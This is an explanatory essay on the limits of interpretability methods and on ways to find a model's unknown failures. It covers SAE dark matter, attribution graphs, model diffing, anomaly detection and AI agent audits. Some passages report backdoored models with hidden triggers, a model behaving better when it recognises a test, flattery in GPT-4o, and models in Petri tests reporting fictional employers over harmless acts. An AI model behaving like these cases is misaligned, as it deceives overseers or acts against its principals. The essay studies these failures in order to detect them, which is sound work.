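Staff, customers and regulators cannot act on a developer's admission that it does not fully understand its model unless the developer specifies what is unexplained. For example, the developer could report that its method fails to rebuild 30% of the variance at layer 20 on messages that mix two languages. Someone could then investigate the failure and check next year whether the figure has fallen. To make a statement like this, researchers have to measure what a method leaves unexplained, find out where it lies and test whether the model uses it.

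### The dark matter of sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) almost never rebuilds an activation exactly. Researchers call the part it misses the reconstruction error, or "dark matter". This error is a list of numbers, like the activation, so researchers can analyse it in the same way.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for two of Google's Gemma 2 models and for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They tested how well a linear regression could predict the error from the original activation. The regression predicts each number in the error by multiplying the numbers in the activation by fixed weights and adding up the results. An SAE always makes the same error for the same activation, so some rule connects the two, and the experiment measured how much of the error follows a rule this simple.

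Suppose a model represents politeness along one direction and the SAE has no feature for it. The error is then the part of the activation along that direction. It doubles when the politeness doubles, so the regression predicts it perfectly. Now suppose the activation contains two independent quantities, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the error is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ. The error averages zero for each value of either quantity, so the best linear prediction is always zero, even though the rule is simple.

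Engels and colleagues found that about half of the error vector, and more than 90% of its length, was linearly predictable. The figures varied between SAEs, from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for the length. The SAEs' reconstructions were about 10% too short, but this shrinkage does not fully explain why the error was predictable. If it did, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation. The similarity between the two directions was only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical.

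The two parts of the error change differently as SAEs grow. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size, provided that the SAEs used the same number of features at once. Suppose a small SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, with 18 percentage points of linear error and 12 of nonlinear error. A larger one might leave 22%, with 10 points of linear error and 12 of nonlinear error. The linear, predictable share of the error would then fall from 60% to 45%, even though the larger SAE is better, because it has learned some of the features the smaller one was missing.

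If this pattern continues, a developer can reduce the linear part of the error by training a bigger SAE but will need another method for the nonlinear part. Engels and colleagues' extrapolation also leaves some linear error at any SAE size. Without enlarging the SAE, they searched for a better combination of its existing features for each activation. This cut the unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

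It is less clear what the nonlinear part consists of. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, in a case where the two parts were about the same size. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features scored about five percentage points lower in an automated test of interpretability. This fits the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features, but the differences are small. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions against inferring a permanent limit from such results. If features lie along a curve, for example, an SAE may need more and more features to approximate the curve more closely, but this alone doesn't prove that the error can never reach zero.

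Part of the linear error arises because a general SAE has too little room for specialist subjects. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable. A hospital examining how a model handles patients' notes should therefore probably train an SAE on such notes before concluding that the model's activations are hard to interpret.

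Different SAEs also tend to have large errors on the same tokens. Engels and colleagues found that they could predict a large SAE's error on each token fairly well by multiplying a small SAE's error by a constant. A team can therefore use a small SAE to find the tokens that a large one will reconstruct poorly. Engels (2025) reports in *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* that these tokens also stay largely the same when the number of active features changes. He suspects that the activations on these tokens contain dense features, which are active on most inputs and which an SAE's sparsity rule therefore discourages.

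In his thesis, he also reduced the damage that the error does by freezing the SAE and training the surrounding model to work with it, which closed 30% to 55% of the gap in prediction loss. But this changes the model that the SAE was meant to explain, so a company that used this method would have to deploy the altered model or show that the original works in the same way.

### Where an attribution graph stops

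In an attribution graph, the same kind of error appears as error nodes. An error node influences later nodes but has no inputs, so anyone tracing an answer backwards has to stop there. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph this affects.

The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or words in the prompt rather than from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced along whole paths back to the prompt.

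The difference matters most when paths are long. If every node gets 80% of its input from readable nodes and 20% from error nodes, completeness is 0.8 however long the path. But the share that can be traced back to the prompt through readable nodes alone is 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) after two steps and only 0.41 after four.

On one prompt, a graph built with a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A graph built with separate transcoders for each layer scored almost the same for completeness, 0.78, but only 0.37 for replacement, which means that nearly two thirds of its influence starts at nodes that nobody can read. A reader could not see this difference from the completeness scores alone. Separate transcoders tend to produce longer paths, which probably accounts for much of the gap. On another prompt, their paths averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3 for the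 cross-layer version.

Averages also hide cases where almost nothing is readable. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for an Office macro that searches files for passwords, written in scrambled spelling and random capitals. The model refused, but the researchers could not trace how it had recognised the request as harmful, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The transcoder's training data contained little text like this. Attackers write unusual text on purpose, so a good average score on ordinary text gives a security team little assurance.

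A low error doesn't guarantee that the graph describes the right mechanism either. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and in the corrected copy that a graph describes, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a similarity of about 0.8) but differed by about 40% in normalised squared error. The differences grew substantially over further layers. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, presents them as hypotheses about circuits for researchers to test with interventions.

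### What never appears in the error

Reconstruction error covers only what a method tries to reconstruct. Anything the method takes as given or never considers is missing from the explanation but doesn't add to the error.

Attention patterns are the most important example. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph correctly connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show how the model got from one to the other. Research on much simpler models had already found the key step, in which attention locates an earlier "Aunt" and copies the word that followed it. The graph would omit this step even if it had no error nodes.

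Graphs also show only active features. A model invents an answer when its features for declining to answer are switched off, so a graph of that answer leaves those features out. Anthropic's researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about "Michael Batkin", a name they made up. They could add inactive features to a graph, but they first had to guess which of the tens of millions were relevant.

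A third gap is in the labels, the human descriptions of features. Ameisen and colleagues say these are usually much too coarse to explain exactly when the features activate. A feature counts as readable in both graph scores even if its label is wrong, so better labels would improve the explanation without changing the scores.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) have different gaps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an NLA describes what an activation contains at one point but can't show how layers combine information or what algorithm they carry out. The model may also be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model trained to misbehave when it receives a secret signal (a backdoor) may be unable to name the signal, even though other methods can detect it. But an NLA might be able to describe information stored nonlinearly, which SAEs and linear probes can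 miss.

### Why the percentages cannot be compared

Reported remainders range from a few per cent to more than 90%, so it is tempting to rank the methods by them.

| What researchers tried to account for | Left over | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of Claude 3.5 Haiku's MLPs, using a cross-layer transcoder | 21.7% | Squared error, averaged across layers |
| Activations at one layer of a Claude model, using an NLA | 20–40% | Variance after scaling every activation to the same length |
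| Activations at one layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the J-space | At least 90% | Variance, with credit only for beating random directions |
| One output of an 18-layer model, using an attribution graph | 39% | Influence that starts at error nodes |
| Neurons of Qwen3-32B, using Cammarata's audits | 2–4% | Neuron poles without an explanation, each counted once |

These figures are percentages of different things. The transcoder rebuilds only what the MLPs add to the residual stream, while an NLA has to account for everything in the stream at one layer except the activation's length. The neuron audits count every pole equally, so an unexplained pole that fires constantly counts the same as one that rarely fires.

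The J-space figure does not measure failure, because *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* did not aim to reconstruct the whole activation. The figure also excludes the variance that an equal number of random directions would explain. If 25 J-lens directions explained 15% of the variance and 25 random ones explained 7%, the reported figure would be 8%. Other methods can describe some of what lies outside the J-space, where the SAE features mostly concern syntax and low-level bookkeeping.

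*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns of a related confusion over the term "dark matter", which researchers use both for unexplained variance and for the share of a graph's influence that comes from error nodes. A team can't calculate one from the other, because an SAE might reconstruct 95% of the variance and still miss the one direction that most of the paths run through.

A better score doesn't always mean a more useful method, either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than their NLAs for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of their five tests of whether the descriptions were informative. This isn't a clean comparison because the models differ, but it is a reason not to choose an NLA by FVE alone.

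To compare two methods fairly, a team would have to apply both to the same activations, divide both errors by the same variance and compare the errors token by token. If one method explains 80% of the variance and another 70%, the second adds little if both fail on the same tokens. But if they fail on different tokens, using both would leave much less unexplained than either figure suggests.

### Small parts with large effects

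The J-space experiments give the clearest evidence that a part of an activation can matter a great deal even when it holds little of the variance. The researchers took Claude Sonnet 4.5's activation after the request "Tell me about" followed by a concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the result into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part typically held only 6–7% of the variance.

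Next, they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and tried to replace its choice using one part at a time, with both scaled to the same size for a fair comparison. The replacement became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials with the inside part and 5% with the outside part. In a related experiment, the outside part had little effect even when the researchers made it several times stronger.

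This shows that the inside part matters for naming a concept, but not that it matters for every behaviour. After the swap from "Spanish" to "French", the model still continued a passage in Spanish. Anyone who claims that part of an activation is important therefore needs to specify which behaviour it is important for.

Researchers can run a similar test on a reconstruction error. They remove the error by replacing the model's original activation with the rebuilt one, then add part of the error back and see whether the original behaviour returns.

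Engels and colleagues used restoration to compare linear and nonlinear error in Gemma 2 9B. Restoring each part repaired the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the part's variance, and the linear part perhaps did slightly better than that. The nonlinear part therefore contains information that the model uses, and variance was a fairly good guide to importance in this test. But the test measured average prediction loss on ordinary text, which would hardly change if some piece of the error affected only whether the model refused a rare request.

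Experiments that remove an error also need a control, because any disturbance may harm the model. Engels and colleagues recount how an unrealistic control misled the field for a while. In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors damaged predictions more than random changes of the same size, which suggested that SAEs were missing something unusually important. The effect disappeared when later studies instead compared the errors with changes in the direction of the difference between two real activations. Models seem to be more sensitive to changes in directions they normally use.

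Even when an SAE's reconstruction error is zero, more than one explanation can fit. Delisle and Tan prove this for the simple case in which all activations lie along one direction. For example, one SAE could rebuild the activation (10, 0, 0) from the directions (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0), each at strength 10, because the second numbers cancel out. Another could use (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87). Both SAEs reconstruct the activation perfectly, but their features have little in common, and neither has a feature for the direction that the model actually uses. If a researcher removes the second feature from the first SAE, about (5, 8.7, 0) remains. Most of that lies in a direction where the original activation had nothing, so the change in the model's behaviour would reveal little about what the feature was for.

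### Setting a limit on what a fast search missed

An auditor could patch each component separately to find which ones produce a behaviour, but a large model has too many. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and patching each one would need a separate run of the model.

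Researchers therefore use attribution patching, which estimates every effect from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that gives slopes:

estimated effect = (altered activation − original activation) × slope

The slope is how fast the output changes when the component's activation changes slightly. The researchers then actually patch the highest-ranked components, which reveals any that the estimate overrated. Components that the estimate underrated are the bigger problem, because the researchers don't check them.

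Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found two common reasons the estimate can be too small. The first is that the model may already give nearly all its attention, say 99.9%, to one word. A slight change then has almost no effect, so the slope is near zero, although a full swap might move the attention elsewhere. The second is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, so its true effect is 0.5. If the estimate overstates the second figure by 10%, it gives 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, ten times too small.

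The improved method recalculates the attention exactly. It also repeats the estimate while blocking one layer's contribution at a time, which breaks up the cancellation. This finds many of the missed components but is not guaranteed to find them all, so the researchers added a statistical check on the rest.

For this check, they choose a random subset of the components that the search ranked as unimportant, patch them all at once and record the effect. They repeat this many times with new subsets. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average of those that don't. If the averages are 0.30 and 0.28, the component's estimated effect is 0.02. With a standard error of 0.01, the 95% upper limit is about 0.02 + 1.64 × 0.01, or 0.036. The highest of these limits is an upper limit on the largest effect that the search missed.

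Kramár and colleagues tried this on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one test, the check revealed the largest missed component fairly early. In another, where the search had missed nothing large, the limit kept falling as they drew more subsets.

The method assumes that effects roughly add up, so its estimates can be wrong when they don't. In a version of the bank model that refuses only when both clues, the postcode and the branch name, are present, patching either one lowers the preference for refusal by 4, and patching both also lowers it by 4. If each subset includes a component half the time, subsets with the postcode always have an effect of 4, while those without it average 2, because half of them include the branch name. The estimate for the postcode is the difference between these averages, 2, which is half its true effect. If each subset includes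 only a tenth of the components, the estimate rises to 3.6, but the auditor needs more subsets to see every component often enough.

Testing random subsets of components can also help the auditor. In the original version, where either clue is enough for a refusal, a search that tests components individually will miss both, but some random subsets include both and reveal an effect. Even if each remaining component has an effect of at most 0.03, a thousand of them could add up to 30, so the auditor should also patch all the supposedly unimportant components at once.

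### Dividing up the parameters

Parameter decomposition, a newer approach, breaks up the model's parameters instead of its activations. Researchers write the parameters as a sum of many pieces, and train the pieces so that the model needs only a few of them on any one input. If it needs 20 pieces out of 1,000 to handle a message about a stolen card, removing any combination of the other 980 should make no difference to its output.

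Random removals are a weak test of that claim. If two of the 980 pieces can each compensate for the loss of the other, and each piece has a 5% chance of being removed, only one removal in 400 will include both. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), from Goodfire, therefore adds an adversary during training that searches for the most damaging removals. Surviving this search is stronger evidence for a decomposition than surviving random removals.

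This approach appeals to organisations that want a full account of a model, because its pieces add up to the model's full set of parameters, but it is still at an early stage. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) recovered known mechanisms in toy models, but could handle only slightly larger and more complex models than the previous method. The 2026 paper applies the idea to a language model and presents the resulting pieces as a basis for further analysis. People still have to work out what each piece does, so even a complete decomposition would not fully explain the model by itself.

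### A worked search for the remainder

Suppose a bank uses a language model to sort customers' messages, so that reports of fraud reach staff at once. The bank can read the model's activations and has SAEs for layers 10, 20 and 30. The numbers in this example are invented.

The team runs 10,000 messages of similar length through the model and computes the squared error for every token at each layer. It divides each group's average error by the variance across all messages, so that the group figures combine into the overall figure.

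| Type of message | Messages | Unexplained at layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 9,000 | 12% | 15% | 18% |
| English mixed with Polish | 800 | 14% | 30% | 24% |
| Pasted computer logs | 200 | 45% | 50% | 48% |
| All messages | 10,000 | 13% | 17% | 19% |

Going by the breakdown, the team would start with the computer logs at every layer and the mixed-language messages at layer 20, rather than with layer 30, as the last row alone would suggest.

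The team next tests whether the model uses what the SAE misses. They replace the activations at layer 20 with the SAE's reconstructions and count how many messages the model sorts differently. As a control, they repeat the test with changes of the same size, taken from the differences between pairs of real activations.

| Type of message | Sorted differently without the error | Sorted differently in the control |
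|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 90 of 9,000 (1%) | 90 of 9,000 (1%) |
| English mixed with Polish | 96 of 800 (12%) | 24 of 800 (3%) |
| Pasted computer logs | 2 of 200 (1%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |

The SAE misses half the variance in the logs, but the model's sorting doesn't seem to depend on that half. The team can leave this gap alone for now, although it should test again if the bank asks the model to summarise logs. The mixed-language messages are a higher priority, because removing their error does four times as much damage as the control.

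The team then restores the error one word at a time in the 96 affected messages. In 72 of them, restoring it at a Polish word about theft, such as "ukradli" ("they stole"), brings back the original result. A linear regression predicts most of the error on these words, which suggests that the SAE lacks a feature it could learn. The team trains the SAE further on mixed-language text and repeats the test on 800 new messages. It needs new ones because it picked this group for its bad result, and a group picked that way often looks better the second time by chance. The unexplained variance is now 20%, and removing the error changes 40 results, compared with 24 in the control.

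The team can't explain the remaining difference, so it records the model version, the layer, the type of message, the size of the error and both counts. It also lists what nobody tested, including the layers in between and the reasons for the attention patterns. Until someone finds the cause, the bank can send mixed-language messages straight to its staff, which is manageable because only 8% of messages mix languages.

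These findings depended on the team's decision to count the mixed-language messages separately. If the team had grouped them with plain English, the combined figure at layer 20 would have been about 16%, which would have hidden the 30% for mixed-language messages. The team can reduce this risk by ranking individual tokens by error across all message types and reading the few hundred with the largest errors.

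## How can failures that nobody thought to test for be found?

The bank's team chose in advance which types of message to compare, but a team can also search for failures without first deciding what they might be. It still has to make some assumption, such as that the worst errors are confident ones, that similar errors occur together, or that an older version of the model is safe. Methods that assume less can find more kinds of failure, but they usually produce more false leads to check.

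### Paying people to beat the model

Attenberg and colleagues paid online workers to find web pages that a hate speech classifier or an adult content classifier got wrong. Workers earned one cent for every five web addresses they submitted and up to 50 cents for each mistake they exposed.

The first versions of the scheme worked badly. Workers waited up to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers added instant feedback, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were much easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers then set a separate task for each kind of error and tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. Workers earned the full 50 cents if the classifier was almost completely confident in its mistake, and less if it was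 less confident.

For comparison, reviewers checked a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each level of classifier confidence. They found errors in 9% of the pages in the hate speech sample, while 27% of the workers' submissions exposed an error. For adult content, the figures were 16% and just over 25%. The classifier had been fully confident when it made a quarter of the errors that the workers found. The workers' finds were also systematic enough for a new model to learn their patterns.

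The workers were looking for failures, so the 27% is not an error rate. The method's main weakness is that people submit only failures they can imagine. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a way to prompt their imagination, in which software works out simple rules for when a model is confident and workers try to find cases that break those rules.

### Following up earlier finds

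Lakkaraju and colleagues used software to choose which cases people check. They tested this method on the classifier trained only on pictures of black dogs and non-black cats. The software first takes the pictures that the model has confidently labelled "cat" and groups those with similar features and similar confidence. It then picks a group and selects a picture from it at random, and a person provides the right label. The software uses each label to help choose the next group.

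This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to choose between slot machines with unknown odds. The software has to balance groups that have already produced errors against groups it has hardly examined. In a standard version, each group's score is

score = average errors per check + √(2 ln(all checks) ÷ checks in this group)

Suppose it has made nine checks:

| Group | Checks | Errors | Average | Bonus | Score |
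|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White chihuahuas | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 1.80 |
| White cats | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Brown dogs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

The software would try the brown dogs next, because one check gives little information about them. Lakkaraju and colleagues also subtract the cost of each check and allow for the errors in a group running out. In their experiment, the software checked the white cats much less often than the two groups of dogs, and it eventually checked all the chihuahuas. It beat checking pictures at random, checking the least confident predictions, and checking the pictures that differed most from the training data.

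The method works only if errors cluster and the available features can separate them from correct predictions. If the software couldn't distinguish a white dog from a white cat, it would do no better than a blind search. Somebody also has to know the right answer for every case the software picks, which is easy when identifying pets but hard when checking a long legal memo.

### Sorting explanations into groups

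A model can label an image correctly for a bad reason, and a search for errors will miss this. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) looked for such reasons directly. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

The researchers made heatmaps showing how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's decision. Their method starts with the output score and passes it backwards layer by layer, dividing it among units in proportion to what each contributed. If a unit's share of the score is 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, those inputs receive 4 and 2.

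One classifier recognised horses as accurately as the best models of the time. Heatmaps showed that it often relied on the bottom left corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed these tags in the dataset of almost 10,000 pictures. Cutting out the tag made the classifier's evidence for a horse much weaker, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari led the model to classify the picture as a horse.

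People can't read thousands of heatmaps, so the researchers automated the first step. They shrank the heatmaps to a common size, grouped similar ones and checked whether the groups were clearly separate. A person then had to inspect only a few groups. The heatmaps for horses formed four groups: one for a horse and rider, one for hurdles and similar surroundings, one for the tag in upright pictures, and one for the tag in wide pictures.

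The same procedure found a problem that the researchers had missed when reading heatmaps by hand. A second model, a neural network, accepted only square pictures, so software filled in the edges of the others. In pictures of aeroplanes, the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a clue for recognising them. Changing how the software filled the edges strongly affected the network's output.

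### When nobody suspects the clue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations generally expose bad clues, as these successes might suggest. They used clues they had added themselves: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They trained image models to rely on one of these clues, and confirmed the reliance by checking that adding the clue to other pictures produced the associated answer more than 85% of the time.

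They then tried three kinds of explanation. Heatmaps show which pixels mattered, concept scores measure how much a chosen concept affected the answer, and a third method ranks the training pictures by how much they influenced it. Heatmaps and concept scores could reveal a tag or stripes to someone who already suspected them and chose the right pictures, but they did much worse with blur. Without pictures that contained the clue, or a concept score for it, the explanations gave no reliable sign that anything was wrong. Heatmaps also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag even when the model didn't rely on it.

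The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a classifier that relied on a planted clue, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the model. When the researchers warned other participants about possible clues, only those who saw concept scores rejected it, with a median of 2.

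Lapuschkin and colleagues had an advantage over these participants because they grouped explanations from a whole dataset, which was bound to include the pictures with tags. A tag is also easy to see once a group of heatmaps highlights it, whereas a blurred background has no obvious place to highlight. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives another reason to let software do the first comparison, finding that explanations often contain a good deal of information about a model's bad clues, but in forms that people can't see.

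### Comparing two models

A team that trusts an older model can check a newer one by examining only what has changed, as programmers review the altered lines of a program. Researchers call this model diffing. Its simplest form requires no access to the models' internals.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model listed the differences between each pair of replies, software grouped similar differences, and a language model summed up each group in a sentence. A judge then checked the sentences against replies to 500 new prompts. The method revealed changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that Google had not documented. For example, the share of replies containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

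A rival method, which compared how often sparse autoencoder features were active on the replies, did about as well. It tended to describe details, such as more vertical bars and hyphens, where the simpler method described tables. But both methods failed when comparing a Gemma model with a copy trained to assume that the user was a woman. The copy's replies to these prompts hardly ever showed the assumption, so no comparison of those replies could have found it.

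A crosscoder instead compares the activations of two models as they read the same text. Like a sparse autoencoder, it learns features for rebuilding activations, but it learns one set for both models. A feature that helps to rebuild only one model's activations may represent something the other model lacks. A standard crosscoder rarely finds such features, because a feature that helps with both models reduces the total error more.

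Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore divided the features into three groups in advance:

rebuilt activation of A = features only for A + shared features

rebuilt activation of B = features only for B + shared features

In tests on artificial data with known answers, this version found more of the real differences but usually also reported more false ones. The researchers then compared real models from different companies and found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they suppressed it, the model tried to produce the text, though it mostly made the words up. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds.

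Jiralerspong and Bricken also found a feature for Chinese Communist Party positions in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents the first as the kind of unknown unknown that ordinary tests can miss. But earlier research had led them to expect both political features, and only the copyright feature surprised them.

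A single comparison can produce thousands of candidates, and most don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers selected promising ones by reading automated descriptions for signs of trouble, so they could have discarded a harmful feature whose description seemed harmless. Results also vary between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs and the American one in four, but narrower features, such as one for Taiwan's status, appeared in only two or three.

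### Comparing a model with its own update

Organisations will most often want to compare a model with its next version. Anthropic suggests that its tool might have caught the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o before release, which is plausible but untested. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their method can work poorly when one model is a further-trained copy of the other. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) likewise finds that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to small changes from further training.

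Simpler tools may do better here, because the two versions arrange their activations in nearly the same way, so a team can subtract one version's activations from the other's. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a sparse autoencoder trained on these differences found many more features specific to the chat version than a crosscoder did. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that even the differences on unrelated text can reveal what a model's extra training was about. An AI agent that could see these differences identified the subject much better than agents that could only talk to the model. Mixing ordinary text into the extra training largely removed the traces, so the method may work less well on commercial models, whose training is more varied.

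Goodfire has proposed exaggerating the change instead. The company replaces the model's score for each possible next token with

new score = score after training + α × (score after − score before)

Suppose training raised the chance of a dangerous reply from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and a single token decides whether the model gives it. With α = 1, the chance rises about tenfold again, to 1 in 100, so a tester would need about 100 attempts to see the reply once, instead of 1,000. The exaggerated model may do things that the real one never would, so testers have to check whether each result also occurs in the real model. Comparing the model before and after training also won't reveal a fault that both versions share.

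### Flagging unusual activity inside the model

Mechanistic anomaly detection needs only one model and a set of inputs on which a team trusts that model's behaviour. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, proposed it in 2022. The standard example is a camera guarding a diamond. The picture may show a diamond because the diamond is there or because a thief has tampered with the camera. The output is the same in both cases, but the model's internal representation of the cause should differ.

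In the simplest version, the team records the model's activations on the trusted inputs and works out which values normally occur together. It then measures how far each new activation lies from that pattern. For two numbers a and b that each average 0, have a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of r, the distance is

d = √((a² − 2rab + b²) ÷ (1 − r²))

If r is 0.9, the activation (2, 2) has a distance of about 2.1. The activation (2, −2) contains numbers of the same size, but its distance is 8.9 because the two numbers normally rise and fall together, and here they have opposite signs. The team would flag this second activation for review.

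EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried this on language models that it had trained to answer wrongly whenever a prompt mentioned someone called Bob. The detector separated these wrong answers from normal ones with an AUC of about 0.95. In a 2024 update, the group reported very good results on many tasks but not all. Methods based on how the model computes its answers did no better than methods that used only its activations. Checking a batch of inputs together worked better than checking them one at a time.

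Unusual requests can be harmless. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of a million daily requests, staff will have 10,000 harmless ones to read, many of which may just be in a new language or on a new subject. The method also misses any fault already present in the trusted inputs. The pneumonia model would have looked normal on the hospitals' records because it treated asthma the same way throughout.

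### Letting AI agents investigate

An AI agent can investigate whatever it notices, without needing a fixed test or a trusted set of inputs. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses AI models in this way. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation to explore. One model then plays the user, invents companies, documents and software tools, and changes its approach depending on how the model being tested replies. Another model scores the conversations for signs of trouble, and people read the worst ones.

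Anthropic ran Petri on 14 models with 111 instructions. Some models tried to report their fictional employers for wrongdoing. When the researchers studied this further, they found that models sometimes did it even when the supposed offence was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water in the sea or putting sugar in sweets. A fixed test for whistleblowing would probably have used real offences and missed this.

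The investigation is less open-ended than it seems, because people write the instructions and choose what the scoring model looks for. The agent may also share the blind spots of the model it is examining, especially if one company built both. A model that recognises the invented setting as a test may behave better than usual. Agents have found some problems that researchers planted, but the researchers had to think of those problems first, so the results don't directly show whether agents can find problems nobody has thought of.

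Agents could also look inside the model, but they would soon have too much to read. If 50 features are active on each token, a reply of 500 tokens produces 25,000 readings. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes early work on reducing this number by averaging the activations over a whole reply and training a sparse autoencoder on the averages. In this example, the agent would then have 50 readings to examine.

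In one test, a Qwen model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The right answer is 88. Ordinary features mostly indicated that the text was about digits and arithmetic. The strongest averaged feature stood for wrong answers to number puzzles, although the method wasn't set up to look for errors. A judge preferred the averaged features as a full description of a reply 77% of the time. But it picked the right reply out of ten 74% of the time using averaged features and 95% of the time using ordinary ones, so averaging also loses detail.

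### Estimating what is still unseen

However a team searches, it has to decide when to stop. The Good-Turing rule, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, can help. It says that

chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ failures found

If a failure picked at random from a list had been the last one found, its type would have been new only if no other failure on the list shared it. The share of failures whose type appears only once is therefore the chance that the last failure would have been of a new type, and the next failure should be of a new type about as often.

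Suppose a company reviews 50,000 randomly chosen conversations with its customer service model and finds 200 failures.

| Times the type was seen | Types | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 8 | 8 |
| Twice | 3 | 6 |
| Three times or more | 9 | 186 |
| Total | 20 | 200 |

The chance that the next failure is of a new type is about 8/200, or 4%. The chance that the next conversation contains such a failure is 8/50,000. If the model has a million conversations a day, about 160 of them will contain a failure of a type the company has never seen. By a standard formula, the margin of error on the 4% is about 3.6 percentage points, so the true chance could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 8%.

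A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the smallest likely number of unseen types. It squares the number of types seen once, then divides the result by double the number seen twice. Here that is 64 ÷ 6, or about 11 types beyond the 20 already known.

The computer scientist Marcel Böhme applied these ideas to software testing in 2018. In fuzzing, a program feeds another program huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks. Böhme treated each kind of behaviour as a species and each input as an observation. The tester can then estimate the chance that one more input will reveal something new, and stop when that chance is acceptably low.

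Fuzzing suits the rule because software can run millions of tests and a crash is easy to recognise. Language models fit it less well. The company's estimate depends on these assumptions:

- Its reviewers chose conversations at random, and future customers will behave like past ones. The rule doesn't apply directly to failures that paid workers or AI agents went looking for. If an agent keeps exploring a weakness it has already found, few types will appear only once and the estimate will be too low. Böhme and colleagues later studied a similar bias in fuzzers that learn from earlier results.
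- Its reviewers recognise every failure they read. If none of them can tell that a piece of tax advice is wrong, that type never enters the table.
- Its reviewers sort failures consistently. Replies in unexpected Russian, Spanish and Arabic could count as one type seen three times or as three types seen once. The first choice adds nothing to the estimate and the second adds 1.5 percentage points.

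The rule also doesn't measure harm, and one of the 160 daily failures could be worse than all the known ones together. If no type appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, but that wouldn't prove that no unknown types remain.

### Predicting failures before tests exist

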